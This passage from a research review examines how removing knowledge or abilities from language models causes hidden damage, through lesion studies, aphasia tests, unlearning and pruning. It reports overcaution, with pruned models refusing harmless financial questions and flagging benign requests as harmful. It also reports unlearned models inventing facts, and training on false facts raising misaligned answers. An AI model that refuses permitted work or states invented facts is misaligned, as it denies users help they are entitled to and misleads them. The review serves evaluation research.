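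Arithmetic may also be fragile under almost any large change to the weights. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted one layer at a time from three models. Without certain middle layers, Llama-3.1-8B often failed sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6, but its writing stayed largely fluent near the points where its math scores collapsed. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted two to seven layers from four small models, including a 1-billion-weight version of OLMo-2. The models kept at most 7% of their original math scores but 20% to 66% of their instruction-following scores.

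General fragility can't easily explain the whole result, because BalancedSubnet damaged different skills than the curvature edit did. It cut the score for judging the plausibility of sentences about sports from 84.0% to 66.4%, and the score for ordering adjectives naturally from 77.2% to 58.8%. The curvature edit lowered these scores by only 0.8 and 4.4 points. The two edits therefore produced a double dissociation, even though both were meant to remove memorized text.

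A better control would be a sham edit, a change of the same kind and size with no specific target. For example, the researchers could have deleted equally large components at random from the same layers. They reported neither such a test nor any task scores for the singular value edit. If that edit damaged arithmetic just as much, curvature would not be needed to explain the loss.

### Larger models and possible repairs

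The task results come only from the 7-billion-weight model. Merullo and colleagues also edited a 1-billion-weight version but reported only recitation and general measures of its text. In that model, perplexity rose from 23.19 to 26.53 after the curvature edit and to 25.41 after BalancedSubnet, so the curvature edit no longer had the advantage.

Larger models might perform arithmetic with more robust mechanisms, or they might have more room for specialized components that this edit would delete. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) proposes that in small models, training on common tasks overwrites what the model has learned about rare ones, while larger models retain more of it. It doesn't establish whether the retained skills would survive a curvature edit. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, lists advanced math in more capable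 models as an open question.

Goodfire also suggests training useful skills back in after the edit. This worked only partly in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, where further training on math problems raised the GSM8K score of a Llama model with deleted layers from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Repair might be easier after the curvature edit, which did less damage.

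Another approach is to intervene only when the model is reciting. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use a probe to detect activations associated with recitation and correct them. On four benchmarks, their method suppressed recitation about as well as strong competing methods, and in several settings it did less harm to other abilities.

### Testing skills that share machinery

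A test battery organized only by topic could easily have missed the arithmetic loss. The passages the researchers tested included web-page code, software menus and Bible verses, which have no obvious connection to arithmetic. Arithmetic was at risk because it used the same components as the memorized text.

Developers could check for this kind of risk before making an edit by running a wide range of tasks through the original model and measuring how strongly each one activates the components they plan to remove. Any task that activates them much more than ordinary text does should have its own test in the battery. Developers would have to repeat this check for each removal method, since the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet damaged different skills.

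The tests should also separate the steps of a task. A lower score on word problems could mean that the model no longer understands the problem or that it can no longer add. Testing it on the same sums without the story, and on similar stories that need no calculation, would show which ability it had lost.

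## Aphasia tests on deliberately damaged language models

Some researchers have deliberately damaged language models and then given them tests from neurology clinics, usually for aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out grammatical words, but they understand language fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. People with anomic aphasia mainly have trouble finding words.

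If damage to a given part of a model always produced the same symptoms, developers could use a short language test to find out what an edit had broken. They might also use a map of these symptoms to decide where to edit.

### The Text Aphasia Battery

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) adapted a clinical test, the Quick Aphasia Battery, for models that only read and write. Their version, described in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, has four subtests of five items each.

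| Subtest | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Connected text | Tell me about your first job. | 19 symptoms, each present or absent |
| Word comprehension | Which object is used for cutting? (six options) | Right or wrong |
| Sentence comprehension | Are babies watched by babysitters? | Right or wrong |
| Repetition | Please repeat exactly: catastrophe. | Exact match |

The aphasia tests for language models leave out everything that needs pictures, sound or gesture, including picture naming. Their scoring of connected text is based on a clinical scheme that rates 27 features of speech on a five-point scale. The adapted version drops eight features, such as pauses and slurring, and scores the other 19 only as present or absent. As a result, a symptom that gets worse after an edit doesn't change the score if it was already present.

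The comprehension items are easy. A model that answers "yes" to every sentence question gets three out of five right. A model could also answer the babysitter question without understanding its grammar, because babies don't watch babysitters. The German sentence battery for brain surgery avoids this problem by using sentences in which either person could be pushing the other. Roll and colleagues plan to add harder items because they expect ceiling effects.

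The symptoms are also hard to score consistently. Five speech-language pathologists rated 561 texts from people with aphasia and damaged models, and two or three of them rated the same text in 82 cases. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Averaged over symptoms, with common ones counting more, kappa was 0.286 between experts and 0.255 between the experts' majority view and an automated scorer, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The automated scorer is therefore about as good as an expert, but the experts often disagreed with each other.

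A simple average over the 19 symptoms would have given 0.061 for the experts and 0.794 for the automated scorer. Some symptoms never occurred in the sample. For these, the calculation gave the experts zero and gave the scorer full marks for never reporting them. Roll and colleagues warn against using this average.

### Damage to small models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used the battery on five models with about 1 billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer has seven main weight matrices, four in the attention module and three in the feed-forward module. The researchers picked one matrix in one layer, set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its weights to zero, and gave the model 20 prompts. They repeated this across matrices and layers, which produced 112,426 scored outputs.

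At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. Feed-forward damage more often led to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic. A Gemma model asked to describe a boy pushing a girl just repeated "the" when one feed-forward matrix was zeroed in an early layer. It repeated "The boy is pushing the girl." when an attention matrix was zeroed in a middle layer.

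Roll and colleagues conclude that attention damage harms fluency and the sounds of words more than feed-forward damage does. But false starts, one of their fluency symptoms, were about one percentage point more common after feed-forward damage. The largest difference for any symptom was 2.7 points, for unclear meaning. When the researchers tried to identify the type of damaged module from a single lesion's symptoms, they were right about 55% of the time on a model left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for guessing. The battery can therefore detect a difference across thousands of lesions but can't reliably identify which type of module a single edit damaged.

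Most of the symptoms were also present before the damage. The table gives the average percentage of texts with each symptom in a category. The human texts are stories from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, mostly from people with aphasia.

| Symptoms | People | Damaged models | Undamaged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
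| Word sounds | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases, off topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

The undamaged models already repeated themselves and drifted off topic, partly because the researchers had them always choose the most probable token, which encourages loops. The averages for damaged models understate how severe the damage was in some of them, because they include many mild lesions and many lesions in late layers, which had little effect.

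In one test, response length distinguished targeted damage from random damage better than the presence of symptoms did. The researchers zeroed one kind of attention matrix in the first 13 of a Gemma model's 26 layers at once, and its responses became 89% shorter. When they zeroed the same number of weights at random as a sham edit, the length hardly changed. Yet 80% of responses had at least one symptom after the targeted damage, compared with 83% after the random damage.

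The location of the damage affected which symptoms appeared. Missing grammatical words and word endings were most common after damage to the earliest layers. False starts and sound-like errors were most common after damage about 60% of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70% had almost no effect. This pattern is tentative because grammar and sound symptoms were rare and the researchers scaled each symptom to its own peak.

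The models did not reproduce human aphasia. Word-finding trouble appeared in 22.2% of the AphasiaBank texts but only 0.3% of the model outputs. Human symptoms also tend to occur together. Among the texts that the speech-language pathologists rated, 50 of 306 human samples fit a classical syndrome, compared with none of 255 model samples.

### No symptoms in a larger model

Roll and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model with 7 billion weights. Damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, either because the model was robust or because the test was too easy.

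There is some evidence that the 7B model was robust. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that disabling random units in a language model lowered its accuracy by less than 1%, and attributed this to self-repair, in which the rest of the network compensates for a missing part. The test battery could also detect heavier damage in the 7B model. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in one kind of feed-forward matrix across several layers caused repetition loops in 41% of responses, while the same damage to an attention matrix caused them in only 2%.

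But the battery doesn't test arithmetic or specialist knowledge, which a model can lose while its language stays intact. Llama-3.1-8B stayed largely fluent after losing middle layers it needed for simple sums, so it would probably have passed most of the battery.

Roll and colleagues also tested the 7B model on 20 items covering grammar and meaning. Zeroing 75% of a matrix in a middle layer did not lower its accuracy. This is weak evidence, because a model that failed 14% of these items would have a 5% chance of passing all 20.

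They may also have tested the wrong layer. In a similar check on a 3-billion-parameter model, damaging one feed-forward matrix in an early layer cut grammar accuracy by 52.5 points. The average drop across the early, middle and late layers was 17.5 points, a third of that, so damaging the other two layers caused no net loss between them. Testing only the middle layer would have missed the damage in the smaller model as well.

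The 7B model was probably harder to damage, since it kept producing normal language after lesions that disrupted some of the smaller models. But it may still have lost abilities that only harder tests of language, facts and reasoning would reveal.

### Studies that found closer matches

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about the clinical analogy in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They used two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. In OLMoE, each layer contains 64 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. OLMo has one ordinary feed-forward network per layer. The procedure had four steps:

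1. Train one copy of the model on 313 samples from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's.
2. Rank the model's components by how much they contributed to each kind of training.
3. Disable the top 0.5% to 2% of components for one type of aphasia.
4. Test the model on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, which combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one score out of 100.

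Targeted damage lowered the score more than random damage of the same size. The undamaged model's response to "How are you today?" was "I am fine, thank you." OLMoE produced only "Yes" after Broca-targeted damage, and OLMo produced "You are not an AI model." after Wernicke-targeted damage.

These examples are suggestive, but the combined score can't show whether a model has Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. The two types differ mainly in how well people understand language compared with how well they speak, so telling them apart requires the separate subtest scores, which the paper does not report. The two kinds of damage produced similar combined scores in OLMo. Wernicke-targeted damage lowered the score faster in OLMoE, but it may just have been more severe.

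Wang and colleagues also used a classifier to check which of the two types of aphasia texts resembled. It assigned 80% to 95% of outputs to the intended type, but those outputs came from the copies trained to imitate patients, not from the damaged models. In people, a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. This clinical cutoff adds little here because the undamaged models scored only 93.97 to 94.82, so even a slight loss could make a model count as aphasic.

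Random damage is also a weak control. The ranking favors components with large weights and strong effects on training, and disabling them would probably harm many abilities. A stronger control would disable components that matter equally for another task.

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared models with individual patients. The patients were 278 people with aphasia who had taken a picture-naming test with 175 pictures. Each answer fell into one of seven categories, such as correct, related in meaning, a real word that sounds similar, or an invented word. The researchers then added random noise to a single layer of LLaVA 1.6 at a time and had the model, which can process images, name the pictures it had named correctly before the damage.

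The researchers tried 4,000 combinations of layer, amount of noise and share of units affected, with 50 random draws of each. For 97.8% of patients, at least one of these 200,000 runs matched the patient's results in six or more categories, within the variation expected when a patient repeats the test. When they used the median result across the 50 draws for each chosen combination, the figure fell to 55.8%. Much of the success therefore came from having so many runs to choose from.

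The researchers checked for chance matches. With only five runs to choose from, 34.9% of patients had a match on at least six categories, compared with 25.8% for artificial results that kept the range of each category but broke the links between them. So the model captured some of how human errors occur together, but its advantage over the artificial results was modest.

The model also rarely made one common human error, replacing a word with a real word that sounds similar. This error made up at most 8.4% of its answers, even when the most vulnerable layer was damaged, compared with about 38% for patients who mainly made this error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that matching a patient's answers doesn't show that the model failed for the same reason.

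Their results do show that damage to one layer can break a larger model. LLaVA, whose language component has 13 billion weights, named only 20% of the pictures correctly on average when the noise was in its first layer. But the noise was typically larger than the weights and affected every matrix in the layer, so this damage was much more severe than the single-layer damage to the 7B model.

### Using lesion maps to plan an edit

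A lesion map shows which abilities a model loses when a certain part is damaged. Someone editing the model also needs to know whether changing that part would remove the unwanted knowledge and leave everything else intact.

The most extreme lesions involve super weights, individual weights whose loss cripples a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that zeroing the known super weights in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on a four-option science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, since the test doesn't require the model to write. In the 1-billion-weight version, accuracy fell to 27%, close to guessing.

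Developers should know where these weights are before editing a model, to avoid disturbing them by accident. They can't find them by size alone. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models, there was no measurable effect. The original method instead identified the weights by the unusually large activations they produce when the model reads text.

Important weights can also be poor places to make changes. Training only 4,096 of the largest weights in OLMo-1B lowered its accuracy on the science test from 60.7% to 26.3%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%.

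Other researchers have used a method from brain imaging to look for units that specialize in language. They find the units that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of invented words, then disable them and test the model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that setting units to zero can put a model into a state that never occurred in training, and that the method may pick out units with unusually large activations. Disabling such units could harm any ability, so researchers would need to test other skills to show that the units are specific to language.

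*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applies the method to other skills and includes two controls, random units and the units least active during the task. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also uses random units as a control. Disabling the 1% of units that responded most to a type of grammar lowered performance on it by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. This is good evidence that the selected units matter for grammar, but disabling them would remove only a small part of the skill.

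There is direct evidence that where a single fact appears to be stored in a model is a poor guide to where to edit it. ROME edits middle layers because causal tracing located facts there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where tracing located the fact. The result held across several models, editing methods and ways of locating facts. This may be because a fact passes through many layers before the model answers, so an edit can override it in a layer where it isn't stored.

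### Double dissociations without separate parts

In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut argued that a double dissociation doesn't prove that two skills depend on separate parts. If it did, a map would be more useful, because a developer could remove one part and keep the other. Plaut trained a small network to produce the meanings of written words, in which concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words.

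*Commentary on Thomas* describes how Plaut damaged a network that had feed-forward connections, which carried information from spelling to meaning, and recurrent connections, which fed information back to refine the meaning. Concrete words had more features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore did more harm to abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections did more harm to concrete words. The result was a double dissociation, even though both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

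Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the disagreement is mostly about terminology, because Plaut's two sets of connections do different jobs and are therefore separable parts, even though neither is dedicated to one kind of word. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had earlier concluded that a network without separable parts produces only single dissociations, provided it isn't so small that individual neurons act as parts. But Bullinaria also describes an exception in which general damage to such a network can produce a double dissociation between common words with irregular pronunciations and rare words with regular ones.

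Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a single-mechanism network in which the apparent double dissociations were extremes of the normal variation in performance. Anyone who damages a model thousands of times and picks out the most striking cases risks mistaking such extremes for real dissociations. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for discovering how a mind is organized, but that particular deficits can still be evidence against particular theories.

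Differences in severity can also create a false double dissociation. Suppose two skills depend on the same resource. Skill A stays at 90% until half of the resource is gone and then drops to 10%, while skill B declines steadily. With 30% of the resource lost, a model might score 90% on A and 70% on B. With 70% lost, it might score 10% on A and 30% on B. The two models have opposite strengths, but they differ only in how much of the resource they lost. Researchers can rule this out by checking that each model outscores the other on one skill.

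The two edits meant to remove memorized text pass that check, because the model was better at arithmetic after BalancedSubnet than after the curvature edit, but worse at judging sentences about sports. A difference in overall severity can't explain that pattern. But by Plaut's argument, arithmetic and sports knowledge could still depend on mostly the same parts of the model, so a developer who tried to remove only one might damage both.

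## Changes in honesty and refusal after a narrow removal

A removal can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. A model that has lost facts about one person may start inventing facts about others, and a model that can no longer write malware may stop answering harmless questions about money. Tests of knowledge and skill can miss such changes, just as ordinary tests missed the impairment in EVR, the accountant whose intelligence scores stayed superior while he went bankrupt.

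### Training on false replacement facts

Some unlearning methods teach the model a false fact in place of the unwanted one. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget where the novelist Stephen King was born could train it on passages that say he was born in Beijing. This gives the developer some control over what the model answers afterwards, whereas suppression methods such as gradient ascent only make the true answer less likely. Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it refuse unrelated questions.

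Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, compared all three approaches on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 200 famous people as targets. They checked for side effects with HaluEval, a collection of general questions with both accurate and hallucinated answers. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and a higher score means fewer of them. To compare methods that forget different amounts, they calculated a ratio:

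hallucination cost = fall in HaluEval score / fall in accuracy on the forget set

For example, a replacement method called AltPO cut Llama's accuracy on the forget set from 92.3% to 28.1%, a drop of 64.2 points. The HaluEval score fell from 70.8% to 45.4%, a drop of 25.4 points. The ratio of the HaluEval drop to the forget-set drop was therefore 25.4 / 64.2, or 0.40. A negative ratio means that the score improved.

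Two methods in the table use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The preferred answer was a refusal in one version and a false passage in the other.

| Method | Approach | Llama score (%) | Llama cost | Mistral score (%) | Mistral cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 70.8 | | 81.9 | |
| Gradient ascent | Suppression | 65.7 | 0.11 | 77.2 | 0.09 |
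| Negative preference optimization | Suppression | 66.2 | 0.08 | 79.5 | 0.07 |
| Rejection tuning | Refusal | 85.1 | −0.35 | 76.4 | 0.11 |
| DPO with refusals | Refusal | 91.8 | −0.44 | 71.5 | 0.43 |
| DPO with false passages | Replacement | 44.9 | 0.50 | 33.5 | 0.97 |
| Counterfactual tuning | Replacement | 38.2 | 1.24 | 70.6 | 0.77 |
| AltPO | Replacement | 45.4 | 0.40 | 56.6 | 0.49 |

Suppression lowered the scores by only 2 to 5 points, while replacement training lowered them by 11 to 48. For Llama, the paper's accuracy figures imply somewhat lower score losses per point of forgetting for counterfactual tuning (1.09) and DPO with false passages (0.47), but the ranking stays the same. Like the damage ratio, this measure can mislead when a removal is weak. Counterfactual tuning took only 11 points off Mistral's HaluEval score, but the loss per point of forgetting is high because accuracy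 on the forget set fell by only 15 points.

Refusal training raised Llama's HaluEval score by 14 to 21 points and lowered Mistral's by 6 to 10. Ye and colleagues suspect that Llama improved because it was refusing too much, which HaluEval rewards. If so, the excessive refusal made the training's effect on Llama's hallucination look like a benefit.

Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the replacement methods made the models more inclined to invent things is less certain, because these methods also did the most damage to other knowledge. For each point of forgetting, Llama lost between 0.61 and 1.30 points of accuracy on the retain set with these methods, compared with 0.28 to 0.54 with the others. A model that has lost facts will give more wrong answers even if it is no more willing to guess. HaluEval is also designed mainly to test whether models can recognize hallucinations, so a lower score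 could partly reflect worse judgment of answers the model did not write.

The replacement passages also contradicted each other. For example, one might say that King was born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. Nearly half the pairs of false passages pushed the model's weights in opposing directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true ones. When Ye and colleagues made the false passages consistent, accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.6% instead of 48.8%, with almost no extra loss on the retain set. They did not report HaluEval scores for that version, so we don't know whether consistent falsehoods would cause fewer hallucinations.

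Models can also invent answers about the removed subject. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, warn that gentler unlearning methods preserve general ability but may leave the model confidently inventing facts. For example, a model that can no longer say that Einstein was a physicist might call him a dancer. They argue that a refusal is better, even though a model retrained without the removed data might also guess. *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes similar hallucinations in models that process images.

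### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried to remove an ability instead of a fact. They wanted a model that could not write harmful answers even when someone got past its refusals. Their method sets selected weights to zero, which is called pruning:

1. For each weight, estimate how much less probable a set of harmful answers would become if that weight were zero.
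2. Estimate how much each weight matters for ordinary, harmless instructions.
3. Prune the weights that rank highest on the first measure, except those that also rank high on the second.

The pruning removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. In one test that bypassed refusals, the average harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's answers fell from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

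Removing weights selected using only requests for malware also made the model much worse at producing hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had excluded examples that belonged to both the training and test categories, so overlap can't explain the result. They found the same effect in nearly every pairing of categories.

This spread was welcome, but the pruning also made the models refuse requests they should have accepted. The table shows results for two of the models before and after pruning.

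| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |
| Factual questions answered correctly (%) | 68 → 64 | 69 → 65 |
| Refuses to explain why a request is harmful (%) | 50 → 100 | 1 → 99 |
| Refuses to say whether a request is harmful (%) | 2 → 18 | 0 → 91 |
| Refuses harmless financial questions (%) | 2.3 → 70.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 |
| Apologizes, then answers financial questions (%) | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 73.0 |

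Both models kept most of their general ability, though instruction following dropped the most. The pruned Llama would be nearly useless for advice on savings, and the pruned Qwen could not screen messages for harmful content, but a developer who looked only at the first two rows would probably have approved both models.

Orgad and colleagues chose financial questions because models learn to refuse some of them, such as requests for help with insider trading. They think some of the pruned weights normally suppress refusal. The models still understood why requests were harmful. When the researchers got past the refusals, Llama's explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 before pruning. But it also labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

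In a separate experiment, researchers pruned weights to stop bad behavior learned in one subject from spreading to others. When they chose the weights using reckless advice about extreme sports, Qwen2.5-14B became significantly worse at coding, a skill that nothing about the subject would have led a tester to check.

A narrow removal can also weaken refusals. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found that weakening refusals in one subject also weakened them in others, while MMLU scores barely changed. Removing a piece of information can have the same effect. In *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026), using gradient ascent to remove a secret destroyed the refusals that safety training had produced. Negative preference optimization did less damage, and RMU hardly affected refusals but left the secret easy to detect.

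### Is further training to blame?

Most unlearning methods are a form of further training, which can change a model's behavior whatever the training is for. Some changes in honesty and refusal might therefore be unrelated to the loss of the targeted capability.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) shows how easily a tester could wrongly blame false training text for a model's failures. A Llama model trained on text containing false facts gave invalid answers to 648 of 768 questions that required it to choose between A and B. But a Llama model trained on true text failed all 768, repeating the same passage each time. Both models had probably overfitted to a small amount of repeated background text.

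The objection doesn't apply to the pruning results, because pruning involves no training. Orgad and colleagues also pruned random weights of similar size in the same parts of the model, a form of sham edit, and this changed almost nothing.

All seven of Ye and colleagues' methods involved further training, mostly with the same settings, but the suppression methods had little effect on HaluEval scores. Training alone therefore can't explain the large drops after replacement training. New facts could explain them, because only the replacement methods taught the models any, and new facts can do damage even when they contradict nothing the models already knew.

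Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated these effects in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained one copy on facts it already knew and another on an equal mix of known and unknown facts. They tested both copies on other facts the original model had known. The first copy got 95.8% right and the second got 78.0%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites three earlier studies that also found more hallucinations after training on unfamiliar facts.

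The damage depended on how much the new facts resembled old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers used random codes instead of realistic names, the model could learn a million new facts with almost no forgetting. Replacement facts about famous people closely resemble what the model already knows, so they would be especially likely to interfere with that knowledge.

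Training on falsehoods seems to do additional harm. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers to math problems, then asked them unrelated open-ended questions. The share of misaligned answers, such as harmful or deceptive ones, rose from 4% with mildly wrong training answers to over 60% with the most absurd ones. General ability was nearly unchanged. A second experiment used pairs of texts that differed only in whether one fact was true or false. Models trained on the true versions behaved normally.

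The model already knew those true facts, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of falsehood from that of novelty. Comparing the false facts with each other gives stronger evidence. Models that asserted the false fact while still representing the true one internally gave the most misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding one outlier. For 11 of 12 facts, misalignment was lower when the training text described a coherent world in which the false fact was true. This suggests that developers who use replacement facts should make them believable and consistent, though nobody has tested that advice on an actual removal.

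A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about any change in its conduct, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If new facts are the cause, one remedy is to penalize changes in the model's answer probabilities during training, which Kaplan and colleagues found cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. To find the cause, a developer can compare the altered model with one that had similar training without the removal. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to separate ordinary learning from damage.

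### Four tests of conduct

These results point to four kinds of test, which developers should run before and after a removal.

The first is calibration, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Testers usually group answers by how probable the model considered them and calculate the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

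Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 90 right, so its calibration error is 0. After a removal, it gets only 60 right. If its confidence has also dropped to 60%, the error is still 0, and the model has lost knowledge without becoming overconfident. If its confidence is still 90%, the error is 0.30. Unaltered models can also be poorly calibrated, so a score taken only after the removal would be hard to interpret. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) measured an error of 0.144 for Qwen3.5-27B, and rescaling the model's probabilities reduced it to 0.062.

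A test for invented facts should ask for free-text answers about the removed subject, unrelated subjects, and people or places that don't exist. Testers should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. If a model that gets 70 questions right and 30 wrong starts refusing 40% of the questions at random, it will give 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 30% of the answers it gives will still be wrong. Reporting only the number of wrong answers would make this model look more honest, as may have happened with Llama after refusal training.

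Tests with harmful requests should score each type of harm separately, including types unrelated to the removal, because refusals can weaken there too. They should also measure how much usable help an answer contains, because a model that has stopped refusing but writes gibberish is damaged in a different way from one that gives working instructions.

Finally, testers should check for needless refusals by giving the model harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest, a standard set of such requests, includes questions such as how to kill a process on a computer. *DualOptim+* (2026) reports XSTest results alongside scores for harmful requests, which makes it harder for a model to look safe by refusing everything.

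A general test set like XSTest may still miss refusals on topics close to the removed one. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" about certain topics, then asked 400 questions about neighboring ones, each worded ten ways. The model gave refusal-style answers 3.4% of the time overall, but 0.5% of the time for questions about space missions and 9.0% for those related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. Testers also need to read past the opening words, because a program that searches for "I'm sorry" could count most of the pruned Qwen's financial answers as refusals.

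## What the surgical and model cases share, and where they differ

The table compares five kinds of brain surgery with five removals or edits in AI models. The last column is a judgment, made with hindsight, on whether anyone could have predicted the loss.

| What was removed | General result | Test that revealed the loss | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner part of both temporal lobes (H.M.) | IQ rose from 104 to 112 | Delayed recall | Yes, if earlier patients had taken memory tests |
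| Corpus callosum | No consistent deficit | Pictures or objects presented to one hemisphere | Not before the animal experiments |
| Cortex under the frontal lobes (EVR) | Superior intelligence | Errands that similar patients had to organize alone | No |
| Tumor near language areas | Median on standard tests: 97.1% → 94.4% | Complex sentences: 79.2% → 64.6% | Yes, from the tumor's location |
| Front of the left temporal lobe | IQ rarely declined | Naming and verbal memory | Yes, from earlier patients |
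| One fact in GPT-2 XL | Random facts: 24.2% before and after | Other facts about the subject: 37.6% kept | Yes, from the edit's formula |
| Hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B | MMLU: 58.5% → 57.4% | Written answers on adjacent topics: 7.85 → 4.50 out of 10 | Yes, from closeness of topic |
| Half the couch photographs | All new photos: 71.5%, against 72.1% after retraining | New couches: 32.0%, against 49.6% | Yes, from closeness of topic |
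| Memorized text in OLMo-2 7B | Average of 27 tasks fell 2.4 points | Multistep arithmetic fell 17.6 points | Not from the topic |
| Harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity: 6.8 → 7.1 | Refusals of harmless financial questions: 2.3% → 70.1% | Not from the topic |

The general result shows little harm in any row, and H.M.'s IQ even rose, but a test that matched the damaged function showed a clear loss in every row. The matching tests were not always harder. H.M. could solve demanding reasoning problems but could not remember having lunch. Several tests worked because they also blocked ways around the loss, such as moving the eyes after corpus callosum surgery or choosing a letter instead of writing an answer.

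Researchers are more likely to write about a loss that surprised them, so these cases are not a random sample. Averages do fall when the damage is broad, as when the biology removal cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by more than 15 points. Two averages can also conflict. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) found that gradient ascent could beat every other method on MMLU even though the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was very high. A developer who checked only MMLU might have chosen a model that predicted ordinary text very badly.

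### Three routes of damage

Some losses affect subjects close to the removed one, such as virology when a developer removes hazardous biology. These losses are the easiest to predict because the developer can rank other material by its similarity to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* uses such a ranking to limit the damage, training more often on the retained examples most similar to the forget set.

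Other losses occur because two abilities depend on the same tissue or weights, as arithmetic and memorized text do in OLMo-2. Most surgical damage is of this kind, because a surgeon removes a piece of tissue that may serve several unrelated functions. A developer usually chooses a subject to remove, and the removal method determines which weights change. In both cases, someone has to measure what the shared part does, by stimulating the tissue or by recording which tasks activate the weights.

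A removal can also change conduct while leaving knowledge largely in place, as it did in EVR and in the pruned Llama model.

One loss can involve more than one route. For example, the Llama model probably refused financial questions because the pruned weights also helped suppress refusals, so shared machinery led to a change in conduct. The three routes are therefore more useful for choosing tests than for explaining a loss afterwards.

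### Where the comparison breaks down

A developer can keep a copy of the original model, test both versions on the same questions and discard the altered one if the damage is too great. A surgeon can't put tissue back, which is why surgical teams do much of their testing before and during the operation. A developer can also repeat the removal to see how much the damage varies by chance. Dolgova and Stich averaged their results over five runs.

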